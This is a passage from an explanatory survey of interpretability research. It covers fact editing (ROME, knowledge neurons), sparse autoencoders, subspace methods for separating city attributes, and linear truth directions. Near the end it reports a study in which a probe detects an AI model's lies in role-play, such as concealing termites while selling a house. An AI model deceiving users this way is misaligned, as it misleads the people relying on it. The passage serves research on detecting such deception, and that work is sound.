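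To remove this bias, they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. The training raised the probability of truthful answers relative to false ones, and could change only what the chosen heads added to the residual stream. With these edits, the random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the result of fine-tuning attention weights throughout the model. The researchers then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these single-head edits matched the full fine-tuning, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy.

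The location still mattered somewhat, since the other 19 single heads fell short. The heads chosen by probes also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers rather than what it writes, but no head was uniquely responsible. A well-trained edit can affect the output through many routes, so its success is better evidence of strong optimisation than of where the model normally represents truthfulness. For the ROME experiments, the corresponding control is an equally well-optimised edit at another layer, and Hase and colleagues found that such edits usually work too.

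### Knowledge neurons

A fact could depend on a few neurons even if editing any of many layers could change it. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for such neurons in BERT, an early model that fills in blanks. The version they used has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, they raised one neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps. At each step they measured how sensitive the probability of "Dublin" was to that neuron, and they combined the results into a score. They kept the neurons that scored highly on most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact.

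The researchers identified an average of 4.13 *knowledge neurons* per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 of them on average, and facts about different relations shared almost none. Setting a fact's neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. When the researchers instead chose neurons only because they were very active, zeroing them reduced the probability by only 1.5 percent.

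So the neurons do contribute to the answer. But there are few of them partly because the researchers adjusted a threshold until the average for each relation fell between two and five. The right answer can also still rank first after a drop of 29 percent.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those". Zeroing the second neuron made plural words less likely, as expected if it encodes grammatical number. But it also made "scattered" less likely, which is not grammatically plural but often comes before plural nouns. The neuron seems to respond at least partly to which words tend to occur together.

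Zeroing these neurons changed the model's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2 percent of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the desired answer between 1.66 and 47.86 percent of the time, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that MLP neurons store patterns of word use and that the rest of the network determines the model's final choice. The experiments support the claim about the final choice better than they support a sharp distinction between word patterns and knowledge, because a model could store a fact across many neurons that each also respond to word patterns.

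Another difficulty is that the neurons depend on the wording of the question. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, searched for neurons separately for each phrasing of a fact and counted what share appeared for more than one phrasing. In LLaMA3-8b, 77 percent of facts fell below the researchers' threshold for consistency, according to three search methods. The percentage depends on the threshold, but even the facts above it had an average overlap of less than 20 percent.

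Chen and colleagues then erased neurons in LLaMA3-8b to see whether this mattered. For the inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons found with one phrasing scored only 0.04 out of 1 on other phrasings, compared with 0.30 for the consistent facts. Erasing every neuron found with any phrasing raised the score for the inconsistent facts to 0.40, but it also made the model worse at predicting the next word in ordinary text, increasing its perplexity by 105 percent. The researchers propose that such neurons are tied to the question rather than the fact, and that attention selects which of them to use. Errors in the search methods could also explain some of the variation, although all three methods showed the same pattern.

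### When an edit doesn't reach what follows from it

ROME avoids some of these problems, since it changes a whole matrix and carries over to rephrased questions about the same subject. But changing a fact should also change the facts that follow from it. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should also place it in France and answer that a visitor from Seattle needs a passport. Niu and colleagues report an earlier finding that edits succeed on paraphrases about 90 percent of the time, but only about 50 percent of the time on questions about such consequences. In their example, a model edited to place Watts Humphrey at Harvard instead of Trinity College should also change the city where he studied from Dublin to Boston.

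They tested ROME themselves on reversed sentences and synonyms. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", and still associated Ottawa with being the capital of Canada. After an edit that made a lawyer the person to see for a toothache, the model's answer for "tooth pain" was still a dentist.

The failure on synonyms fits ROME's algebra. The researcher computes the key from one form of the subject's name. Another name for the same thing may produce a key that overlaps little with the first, in which case the edit has little effect when the prompt uses that name. Results on reversed sentences are weaker evidence against ROME in particular, because "Italy" is still a correct answer in the capital example and ordinary training also often fails to link a fact in both directions (the reversal curse).

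Edits can also damage facts they were not meant to change. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a small transformer on an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in three circular orders. Each fact stated which entity was one to four steps away from another in either direction. After training, the model's internal representations of the entities also formed rings. Giving one entity a new neighbour consistently would require changing several related facts, such as which entity is two steps away. Editing with ROME distorted the ring, which damaged the model's recall of other facts and its ability to infer facts it had never seen stated. The damage was greater the further the edit moved an entity around the circle.

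Nishi and colleagues found similar distortions when they edited facts about the days of the week in pretrained Llama and Mamba models. Days form a cycle, so changing one has obvious consequences for the others. Changing an athlete's sport has far fewer, so it may cause less distortion. It can also be unclear what *should* follow from a false fact. If a researcher edits a model to output that Reggie Miller, not Michael Jordan, won the NBA's 1998 most valuable player award, the edit doesn't determine whether the model should also place Miller on Jordan's team. Some failures to update implied facts are therefore clear errors, but whether others are errors depends on which imaginary world the researcher had in mind.

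### Editing the lookup instead of the output

Hase and colleagues suggested that understanding a model's mechanism better may not always help in changing its behaviour. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) give evidence that it can help if researchers choose the edit site by its role in recall. They distinguish two ways of finding a site. Output tracing, which includes causal tracing, ranks components by their effect on the final answer. The other method identifies the stage at which the model looks up a subject's properties, before attention extracts the one needed to answer the question.

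The distinction matters because the old fact can survive a successful edit. Suppose a researcher changes only the heads that extract "Seattle" from the enriched state of the Space Needle. The usual prompt may now yield "Paris", but "Seattle" is still present at "le", and a differently worded question might still produce it. Editing the MLP layers that put it there should remove it for every later component.

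Guo and colleagues tested this in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For facts about athletes, they trained probes on each layer and chose the MLP layers over which the probes' accuracy in predicting the sport rose sharply. For CounterFact, whose answers don't fall into a few classes that a probe could learn, they first found the components that directly affected the answer's logit, then the MLP layers that most affected it through those components. They fine-tuned only the chosen parts and gave the lookup, tracing and random selections the same number of parameters.

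Edits at the lookup stage were more robust than edits at sites found by output tracing. After lookup edits, the old answer was harder to recover with multiple-choice questions, and models retrained on half of the original facts relearned the other half more slowly or not at all. Probes also showed that the intermediate states had shifted further towards the new answers. Edits guided by output tracing often did no better than updating the whole model, and they changed the extraction components more than the lookup.

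Guo and colleagues therefore agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, but not about localisation in general. Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether the new answer appeared, which edits at many different layers can achieve. Guo and colleagues checked whether the old answer had gone, which seems to depend more on where the edit is made. Their lookup sites were still groups of MLP layers, and finding them took manual analysis. The results support editing a stage of the computation, but they don't identify a small set of weights specific to one fact.

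### How many facts fit into one matrix

There may be no separate set of weights for each fact. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses MLP layers as Hebbian memories, a kind of associative memory. A Hebbian memory stores a fact by multiplying its value by its key to form a matrix, and stores many facts by adding their matrices together.

In this invented example, a layer with three neurons stores two facts. The Space Needle has the key (1, 1, 1), and "Seattle" has the value (1, 1). The Eiffel Tower has the key (1, 1, −1), and "Paris" has the value (1, −1).

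| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix for the Space Needle | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Matrix for the Eiffel Tower | 1, 1, −1 | −1, −1, 1 |
| Sum, which the layer stores | 2, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 2 |

Multiplying the stored matrix by the Space Needle's key gives (4, 2). The model then scores each city's value against this output by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. "Seattle" scores 6 and "Paris" scores 2, so the memory returns the right city. For the Eiffel Tower, the output is (4, −2), and "Paris" scores 6 and "Seattle" scores 2. The wrong city scores above zero because the two keys overlap, an effect called *cross-talk*.

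Every number in the stored matrix is the sum of a contribution from each fact. Even the three zeros are each the sum of a 1 and a −1. Removing only the Space Needle's fact requires subtracting 1 from all six numbers. Switching off the third neuron instead leaves "Seattle" and "Paris" tied for both towers. A search for knowledge neurons could rank that neuron highly for either fact, although it helps store both.

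Cross-talk grows as the layer stores more facts. Garcia and colleagues show that, if keys and values point in random directions, its size relative to the correct signal grows in proportion to √(F log F / (md)), where F is the number of facts, m the number of neurons and d the length of the output vector. The layer can tell the answers apart as long as this ratio stays small enough, so the number of weights it needs grows in proportion to F log F. Going from a thousand facts to a million would take about two thousand times as many weights. No design can improve on this growth rate, because picking out one answer among F possibilities takes about log F bits of information for each fact. Real keys and values cluster together, so storing them takes more weights.

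Garcia and colleagues point out that models in which individual neurons store facts use weights less efficiently than models that share weights across facts. Language models appear to store facts at close to the best possible rate, which is a reason to expect that they share weights too. But the analysis covers layers that the researchers constructed in single-layer transformers, and it doesn't establish how a pretrained model arranges its facts.

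In such a memory, editing one fact unavoidably disturbs others whose keys overlap with its own, as happened to the key (1, 0) in the ROME example, and the disturbance accumulates with each further edit. Garcia and colleagues compared several editing methods on a synthetic task about books and their authors. After changes to 10 percent of the facts, AlphaEdit, a method designed to protect existing facts, scored 0.550 out of 1 on a combined measure of success, paraphrasing and side effects. The researchers' own method scored 0.999. It trained a new MLP layer on the full revised list and replaced the old layer with it, without locating the weights behind each fact.

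## Separating the attributes of a city: features, neurons and trained subspaces

When a language model reads the name "Paris", it retrieves several facts about the city, such as its country, continent and language. Facts that share weights may be hard to separate there, but they could still occupy separate parts of the activation at the city's name. Researchers test this by trying to change one attribute alone, for example by trying to make the model place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. No real city fits that description, so the edit can't succeed by simply replacing Paris with Tokyo, which would change the continent too.

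To make such a change, a researcher must choose which parts of the activation to replace. These can be neurons, SAE features, or subspaces (sets of directions) trained for the purpose. In this research, "neuron" usually means one coordinate of any activation vector, including those in the residual stream.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The *encoder* turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, and the *decoder* turns that list into an approximation x̂ of the original activation:

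f = ReLU(Ex + e)

x̂ = Df + d

Here E and D are matrices, e and d are vectors of constants, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, so the decoder adds up directions in proportion to their strengths. The list of features is usually several times longer than the activation, but only a few features should be active at once. Training adjusts all these numbers on activations from a large amount of text so as to minimise

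loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The squared distance between x and x̂ is the *reconstruction loss*. The other term, the *sparsity penalty*, adds to the loss for active features, and λ sets how much it adds.

Suppose an SAE has three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), and its input is the activation (3, 4). The table compares three ways to describe this activation when λ = 1.

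| Active features | Reconstruction | Reconstruction loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 3, B at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| C at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| C at 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The penalty favours C alone over A and B together. It also pushes the value of C slightly too low, an effect called *shrinkage*. A *top-k* SAE avoids shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest features. If the encoder measured how far (3, 4) points along each direction, it would get 3 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C. With k = 1, it would keep only C at 5, which reconstructs the activation exactly.

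In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) measured shrinkage in a small artificial network. When Bal readjusted the feature strengths after training without changing which features were active, the strengths rose by 22.5 percent in an SAE with a penalty and hardly changed in a top-k SAE.

Neither kind of SAE can show how the network produced (3, 4). Both would still return C if the network had combined property A at strength 3 with property B at strength 4, because both rely on the assumption that the simplest description is the right one. SAEs are also trained without labels for countries, so researchers have to work out afterwards which features, if any, concern countries.

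### Swapping one attribute between two cities

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for comparing ways of separating attributes. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of the 3,552 cities has a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

To test a proposed "country" part of the activation, the experimenter runs the model on a sentence about Tokyo and saves the activation at the city's name. The experimenter then runs the model on "Paris is in the country of" and replaces only the country part of the activation at "Paris" with Tokyo's. The model should now answer "Japan". The same replacement in "Paris is in the continent of" should leave the answer as "Europe". Researchers call this form of activation patching, applied to part of a vector, an *interchange intervention*.

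The *Cause* score is the share of cases in which the targeted attribute changes as intended, and the *Iso* score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The *Disentangle* score is their average. If a country swap succeeds in 90 percent of cases but preserves other attributes in only 40 percent, it scores 65. Replacing the whole activation can score well on Cause but poorly on Iso, while leaving it unchanged does the reverse. Both average around 50, so a score near 50 is not evidence that a method has separated the attributes.

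### Training a subspace for the country

A neuron may contribute to several attributes even when the attributes have separate directions. Suppose a model reads a city's country along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and its continent along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). If the activations of two neurons are (1.4, 0.2) for Paris and (−1.4, −0.2) for Tokyo, then Paris has a value of 1 along both directions and Tokyo has a value of −1 along both.

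| Part of Tokyo copied into Paris | Resulting activation | Country | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (−1.4, 0.2) | −0.68 | −1.24 |
| Country direction | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 | 1 |

Copying the neuron changes both attributes, but copying the country direction changes only the country.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns such directions without changing the model's weights. It starts with random perpendicular directions, then repeatedly swaps the activation's components along them between two inputs and adjusts the directions to make the desired answer more likely. The original method trains only on changes that the swap should cause. Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version that also trains on attributes that the swap should leave unchanged.

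They compared these methods on Llama2-7B. One was to learn a *mask* that selects the neurons to swap. Another was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The SAE turned each activation of 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features. The table gives Disentangle scores averaged over the five types of entity.

| Part swapped | New entities | New prompts |
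|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA directions | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Neurons chosen by a mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS subspace | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS subspace | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Even the best method left many attributes entangled. Country and language were hard to separate, as were latitude and longitude, while language and continent were easier. All five supervised methods had trouble separating the same pairs, which suggests that the entanglement is in the model and not just the result of one method's failure. Separation improved in later layers. For the country subspace, the share of other attributes preserved rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

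The comparison was somewhat unfair to the SAE. Huang and colleagues chose SAE features with a classifier that predicts the attribute, but trained the neuron mask directly on the results of swaps.

### Subspaces that use a dormant path

DAS is trained on the same result used to evaluate it, so it may change the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised this objection in 2023.

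Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for Paris and −1 for Tokyo, but no later component uses it. The second coordinate is 0 for every city, but a value of −1 would make the model answer "Japan". Swapping either coordinate alone between the two cities doesn't change the answer, because later components don't use the first and the second is the same for both cities.

DAS could nevertheless choose the diagonal direction between the two coordinates. Paris is at (1, 0) and Tokyo at (−1, 0). Moving Paris along the diagonal until its projection onto that direction matches Tokyo's gives (0, −1). The model now answers "Japan" because the second coordinate is −1. The swap has used a difference in the first coordinate, which the model ignores, to activate a normally dormant path through the second.

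This would also work for new cities, so success on held-out cities doesn't rule it out. Better evidence would come from removing the part of the subspace that later components can't read and repeating the swap with what remains. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that some intuitively correct explanations would also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the illusions found in practice came from how the subspaces were trained and evaluated. Still, a high DAS score can show that changing a subspace controls the answer without showing that the model ordinarily uses that subspace to represent a city's country.

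### Four open SAEs on GPT-2 small

*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) makes the comparison fairer by training the same kind of mask on neurons and on SAE features. It tests four public SAEs: a top-k SAE from OpenAI, a standard one by Joseph Bloom, and two from Apollo Research that were also trained to preserve the model's output. Because GPT-2 small does poorly on geography, each prompt includes five worked examples, and the paper uses only 40 cities with single-token names that the model could place correctly.

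The table shows the layer 1 results for attempts to change the country and keep the continent. The last column is the share of answers the model still got right when the researchers replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, without swapping anything.

| Units | Country changed as intended | Continent preserved | Disentangle score | Right after reconstruction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
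| Neurons | 96% | 46% | 71 | 100% |
| DAS subspace | 94% | 93% | 94 | 100% |
| OpenAI SAE | 95% | 51% | 73 | 95% |
| Bloom SAE | 49% | 36% | 43 | 56% |
| Apollo SAE, first version | 84% | 24% | 54 | 67% |
| Apollo SAE, second version | 86% | 33% | 59 | 1% |

The OpenAI SAE roughly matched the neurons, the others did worse, and none came close to DAS. Some of the low scores are probably due to damage from reconstruction rather than entangled features, since a reconstruction that loses half of the model's knowledge of cities is unlikely to score well on a test of that knowledge. With the second Apollo SAE, swapping the country worked in 86 percent of cases, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that reconstruction alone had left almost no correct answers.

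The neuron scores are also less impressive than they look. To change the country, the mask selected 89 percent of the neurons, which is close to replacing the whole city. To change the continent, it selected only 12 percent, which left the country the same in 97 percent of cases but gave the right continent in only 48 percent. Swapping everything in the country test and nothing in the continent test could give similar results if nearly half of the city pairs were on the same continent. An SAE that matches the neuron baseline may therefore have barely separated the two attributes.

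DAS scored about 95 through the first seven layers, which suggests that the information is separable along some directions in GPT-2 small. But the researchers split pairs of cities at random between training and testing, so the same cities could appear in both. Their result is therefore weaker evidence of a general country subspace than Huang and colleagues' tests on new cities.

### The same test in newer models

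Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeated the city test on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They trained a mask to select from the neurons, PCA directions or SAE features. Later that year, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) reported results from an open competition on the benchmark in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. One entry extended DAS by passing the rotated activation through tanh, which squeezes every number to between −1 and 1. The table gives the percentage of correct outcomes in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers.

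| Part swapped | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| PCA directions | 62 | 48 | 53 |
| SAE features | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| Neurons | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| DAS subspace | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| DAS with tanh | 84 | 70 | 72 |

SAE features did slightly better than PCA but worse than neurons. In the best layer for the country test, SAE features scored 57, neurons 59, DAS 64 and DAS with tanh 79. In Gemma-2-2B, which the competition entry didn't cover, DAS again did best, followed by neurons, SAE features and PCA. For the country, however, swapping SAE features did no better than replacing the whole activation.

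The gains from tanh could mean that directions alone describe these attributes poorly. Arad and colleagues warn, however, that a sufficiently flexible method could learn the attribute itself instead of finding it in the model. Another entry, which added a small neural network, did about as well as the simpler tanh version, so the extra flexibility seems to have helped little. Both methods still need controls to test whether the model uses what they found.

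SAEs do worse than DAS, as expected, because DAS trains on the particular attribute while an SAE has to serve for everything. A better comparison is with another method that learns without labels. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divides activation space into up to 32,000 regions, each with a centre and ten directions of variation around it, and describes an activation by its region and its offset from the centre. On localisation tests, this method outperformed large SAEs, did better than masks over neurons on five of eight tasks, and often came close to DAS. The lack of labels therefore can't fully explain the SAEs' weak results. Part of the reason may be that SAEs describe every concept with separate directions that apply throughout the space.

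### Features for known and unknown names

SAE features have been more successful at showing whether a model knows anything about an entity. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) grouped names of films, cities, songs and athletes by whether Gemma 2 models could answer questions about them, then compared the models' activations for the two groups. Some features were active mainly for known names and others mainly for unknown ones, across these kinds of entity.

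When the researchers strengthened an unknown-name feature, the chat model tended to refuse questions about entities it knew. Strengthening a known-name feature made it more likely to invent answers about entities it didn't know. These interventions support causal localisation, though not of facts. A known-name feature seems to indicate that the model has recognised the name and can try to answer, but it doesn't contain facts such as which country Paris is in.

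This distinction may be easier for an SAE to find because it has only two values and applies to every name. A city's country has many possible values and is closely related to its language and continent. This explanation is plausible, but the two sets of experiments don't test it directly.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues found in 2025 that an SAE with a larger dictionary does not find all the same features as one with a smaller dictionary. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, summarise this result as showing that no set of basic features is independent of dictionary size. A feature for European cities in a small dictionary might, for example, become separate features for French and German cities in a larger one. If SAE features were the model's basic units, the larger dictionary should find the same ones and perhaps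 add some that the smaller one missed.

The sparsity penalty can also keep a general feature inactive when a more specific one includes the same information, which researchers call *feature absorption*. In the example with three directions, A is inactive for (3, 4) even if the network put A there, because C gives a shorter description. Similarly, a France feature might stay inactive at "Paris" because a Paris feature already includes the country. Swapping the France feature would then leave the city's country unchanged. Absorption could be one reason SAEs do badly on the city test, although the benchmark results don't establish this.

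Choosing the right sparsity is also difficult, because an SAE with lower reconstruction loss can recover fewer of the true features. Bal trained top-k SAEs on an artificial network that represented 22 known features in eight dimensions. With k = 4, the SAE recovered all of the features with a reconstruction loss of about 0.011, while with k = 13 the loss fell to 0.0003 but the SAE recovered only 11 percent of them. Researchers can't check this in a real language model, because they don't have a list of its true features.

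Leask and colleagues themselves suggested choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. Another response is to train nested dictionaries, known as Matryoshka SAEs, in which the smaller dictionaries must reconstruct the activation without the larger ones. This encourages general features to survive alongside specific ones. With either response, researchers can defend SAEs as useful tools, but they give up the claim that one particular dictionary lists the model's real parts.

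### Random dictionaries

A more basic doubt is whether training an SAE finds structure in the model at all. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who froze the encoders and decoders of some SAEs at random values. These SAEs performed about as well as fully trained ones at causal editing and at sparse probing, in which a classifier detects a property from a few features.

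Defenders of SAEs can reply that the tests are at least partly at fault. If a random dictionary passes a test, passing it is poor evidence that a trained dictionary has learned something, but this doesn't prove that the trained one has learned nothing. Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts researchers hadn't thought to look for than for acting on known ones. Changing which country a model places a city in means acting on a known concept, so they would leave it to other methods.

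Some evidence also suggests that trained features have effects that random directions lack. In Qwen3-1.7B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen simultaneously suppressed three features associated with a philosophical style of writing. The model then answered some requests for recipes and tyre-changing instructions with sentences that had placeholders where the content should be. A strict detector found such placeholders in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers used random directions that distorted the residual stream by the same amount. Two other models also showed a difference between features and random directions. The random directions still reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third. The experiment shows that the direction of a change matters as well as its size, but it doesn't validate the names given to features.

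### What a feature's label leaves out

Researchers usually test a feature's name by steering with that feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that other strengths can suggest a different interpretation. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B seemed to represent disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5 percent of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. At a moderately high strength, the model instead answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and at a higher strength the disclaimers disappeared.

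Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, so part of the change may be due to the model breaking down. Suppressing a feature in Gemma-2-2B replaced disclaimers with a collective "we" voice, without the same loss of coherence. The labels for these features describe the texts in which they are normally active, but don't predict what happens across the range of possible interventions.

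A feature can also have the right direction and still fail to detect the property it matches. Bal found that 17 of 22 closely matched features in a poorly trained SAE were never active when their property was present, compared with two in a well-trained SAE. Some of these failures occur when a network represents two properties in opposite directions. One SAE feature can match both directions if the researcher ignores the sign, but ReLU lets it respond to only one. Removing the feature then has no effect on the other property, although pushing the activation opposite to the feature's direction can still produce that property. When Bal tested an SAE for GPT-2 small, only one of the seven matched features failed this way, too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

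Even features that respond and affect the output may not be necessary. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied the task in which GPT-2 small must work out who received a gift. Removing an SAE feature for a particular name reduced the model's preference for the right answer, but with fifteen such features removed together, the model was still right on 98 percent of prompts. The features that distinguished names most sharply tended to have weaker causal effects.

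One reply is to choose and describe features by what they do to the output. In a separate 2025 paper, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguished input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes. A feature rarely scores highly on both. Steering worked much better when they selected features for their effect on the output, so some poor results may come from choosing the wrong features.

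But a feature's effect on the output can vary with the prompt. Hoang and colleagues removed individual features from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared the changes in the logits. They rarely found a feature whose removal had the same kind of effect in every context. Features for copying words from the prompt had especially scattered effects, which makes sense because the copied word differs each time. Features for a city's country had less scattered effects, but these still usually spanned several directions in logit space.

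The mask for the country test also selected many features, 12,900 in a standard SAE and 2,828 in a top-k SAE, from dictionaries of about 65,000. These totals cover thousands of prompts about many cities, so only some of the selected features would be active for Paris. Still, they give little support to the idea that an SAE isolates "country" as a single feature that a researcher could change from France to Japan.

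## Telling true statements from false: one direction for many facts

A statement is either true or false, just as a name is either known or unknown to the model, and this applies to statements about anything. If a model marked all true statements in the same way, a single direction could distinguish "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Japan", and correct translations from wrong ones.

### Three ways to compute a direction

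The researcher starts with activations from two groups of inputs, such as true and false statements, all taken from the same layer and position in the text. The *difference of means* is the direction found by subtracting the false group's average activation from the true group's. To score a new statement, the researcher multiplies its activation by this direction, number by number, and adds up the products to get a total that should be higher for true statements.

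Another method uses pairs of inputs that differ mainly in the chosen property. The researcher subtracts one activation in each pair from the other and uses PCA to find the direction along which the differences vary most. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, used this as their standard method, typically with 5 to 128 examples. PCA doesn't need labels, but it doesn't determine which end of the direction stands for truth, so they used labelled examples for that and to choose a layer.

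A *linear probe* estimates the probability that a statement is true as σ(θ · x), where x is the activation and the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the vector θ until the probabilities fit the labels, and θ then serves as the direction.

High accuracy on new inputs shows only that a direction correlates with the property. Zou and colleagues therefore recommend further tests. Adding or subtracting the direction tests for a causal effect, removing it tests whether it is necessary, and putting it back after removing the property altogether tests whether it is sufficient. To remove a direction v from an activation x, the researcher subtracts the part of x that points along v:

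x − ((x · v) / (v · v)) v

For example, removing the direction (2, 0) from the activation (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).

### How wording can tilt a direction

All three methods can pick up something that only correlates with truth in the examples. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The truth coordinate is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The association coordinate is 1 when the sentence names a city and its own country, and −1 when it names a city and another country, whether or not the sentence contains "not".

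If the researcher uses only affirmative statements, the true ones average (1, 1) and the false ones (−1, −1), so the difference of means is (2, 2). If the researcher also includes negated statements, the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the difference is (2, 0).

| Statement | Activation | Score along (2, 2) | Score along (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 1) | 4 | 2 |
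| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −1) | −4 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 |

The direction learned from affirmative statements perfectly separates true from false among other affirmative statements, but it gives every negated statement the same score. If the association coordinate varied twice as much, the same procedure would score false negated statements above true ones. Steering along this direction also changes the association coordinate. Adding (2, 2) to "Paris is not in France" gives (1, 3), which has the truth coordinate of a true statement but three times the normal association.

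Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2023 that a classifier other researchers had trained on affirmative statements did not generalize to negated ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) suggests that such a classifier may detect how closely the terms in a statement are associated, rather than whether the statement is true. In its data, the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives to a statement had a correlation with truth of 0.85 for statements that place a city in a country, but −0.63 for the negated versions, because the model still gives a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in".

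### A mark at the end of the sentence

To find out where a model represents the truth of a statement, Marks and Tegmark used activation patching. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples followed by the claim that Chicago is in Canada, and asked for a label. They then copied in activations, one at a time, from a run in which Toronto replaced Chicago, making the claim true. The answer was affected by groups of states at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to write the label. They focused on the group at the end of the statement and took activations from the full stop at layer 15.

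Directions computed from statements on one subject transferred surprisingly well to another. In the 13-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95 percent accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. The two subjects have almost nothing in common, so the probes can't have relied on facts about numbers.

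At layer 12 of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the direction for their negations. The two lined up only in later layers. The directions for "larger" and "smaller" statements were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model but the same in the 70-billion-parameter one. Larger models may therefore represent truth more abstractly, although this comparison covers only one family of models.

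As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate likely from unlikely continuations of text that stated no facts. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability diverge, so a truth direction doesn't just measure how likely the text is. But all the statements in the main datasets were simple and uncontroversial, so they acknowledge that they could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

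### A second dimension for negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that a model needs two directions to mark truth across affirmative and negated sentences. They approximate the activation of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τg + τps

where μ is the average activation for the topic and wording, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g is a general truth direction. The vector s is a polarity-sensitive direction, which points towards truth in affirmative statements and towards falsehood in negated ones. With μ at zero, g = (1, 0) and s = (0, 1), the formula gives exactly the four activations in the Paris example. A direction trained only on affirmative statements is a mixture of g and s, which explains why it fails on negated ones.

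They estimated both vectors in the chat version of LLaMA3-8B at layer 12, using six topics that ranged from chemical symbols to classes of animal. A randomly chosen true statement scores higher along g than a randomly chosen false one about 98 percent of the time. Two principal components explained more than 60 percent of the variation connected with truth. Adding German sentences, or statements joined by "and" or "or", produced no important third component. The same two-dimensional pattern appeared in Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2 models. But the two components explained only about 10 percent of the variation in the raw activations, because most of that variation is unrelated to truth.

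The account makes little practical difference for new topics. A classifier based on g was 93.9 percent accurate on these, and an ordinary probe trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements was 94.6 percent accurate. The difference was larger when Bürger and colleagues had the model play roles, such as an estate agent selling a house with termites. Their classifier, trained only on plain factual statements, distinguished lies from truthful replies with 93.8 percent accuracy, compared with 79 percent for the ordinary probe. One of the researchers had sorted the model's 208 replies by hand, and the test used only the 104 that were unambiguous.

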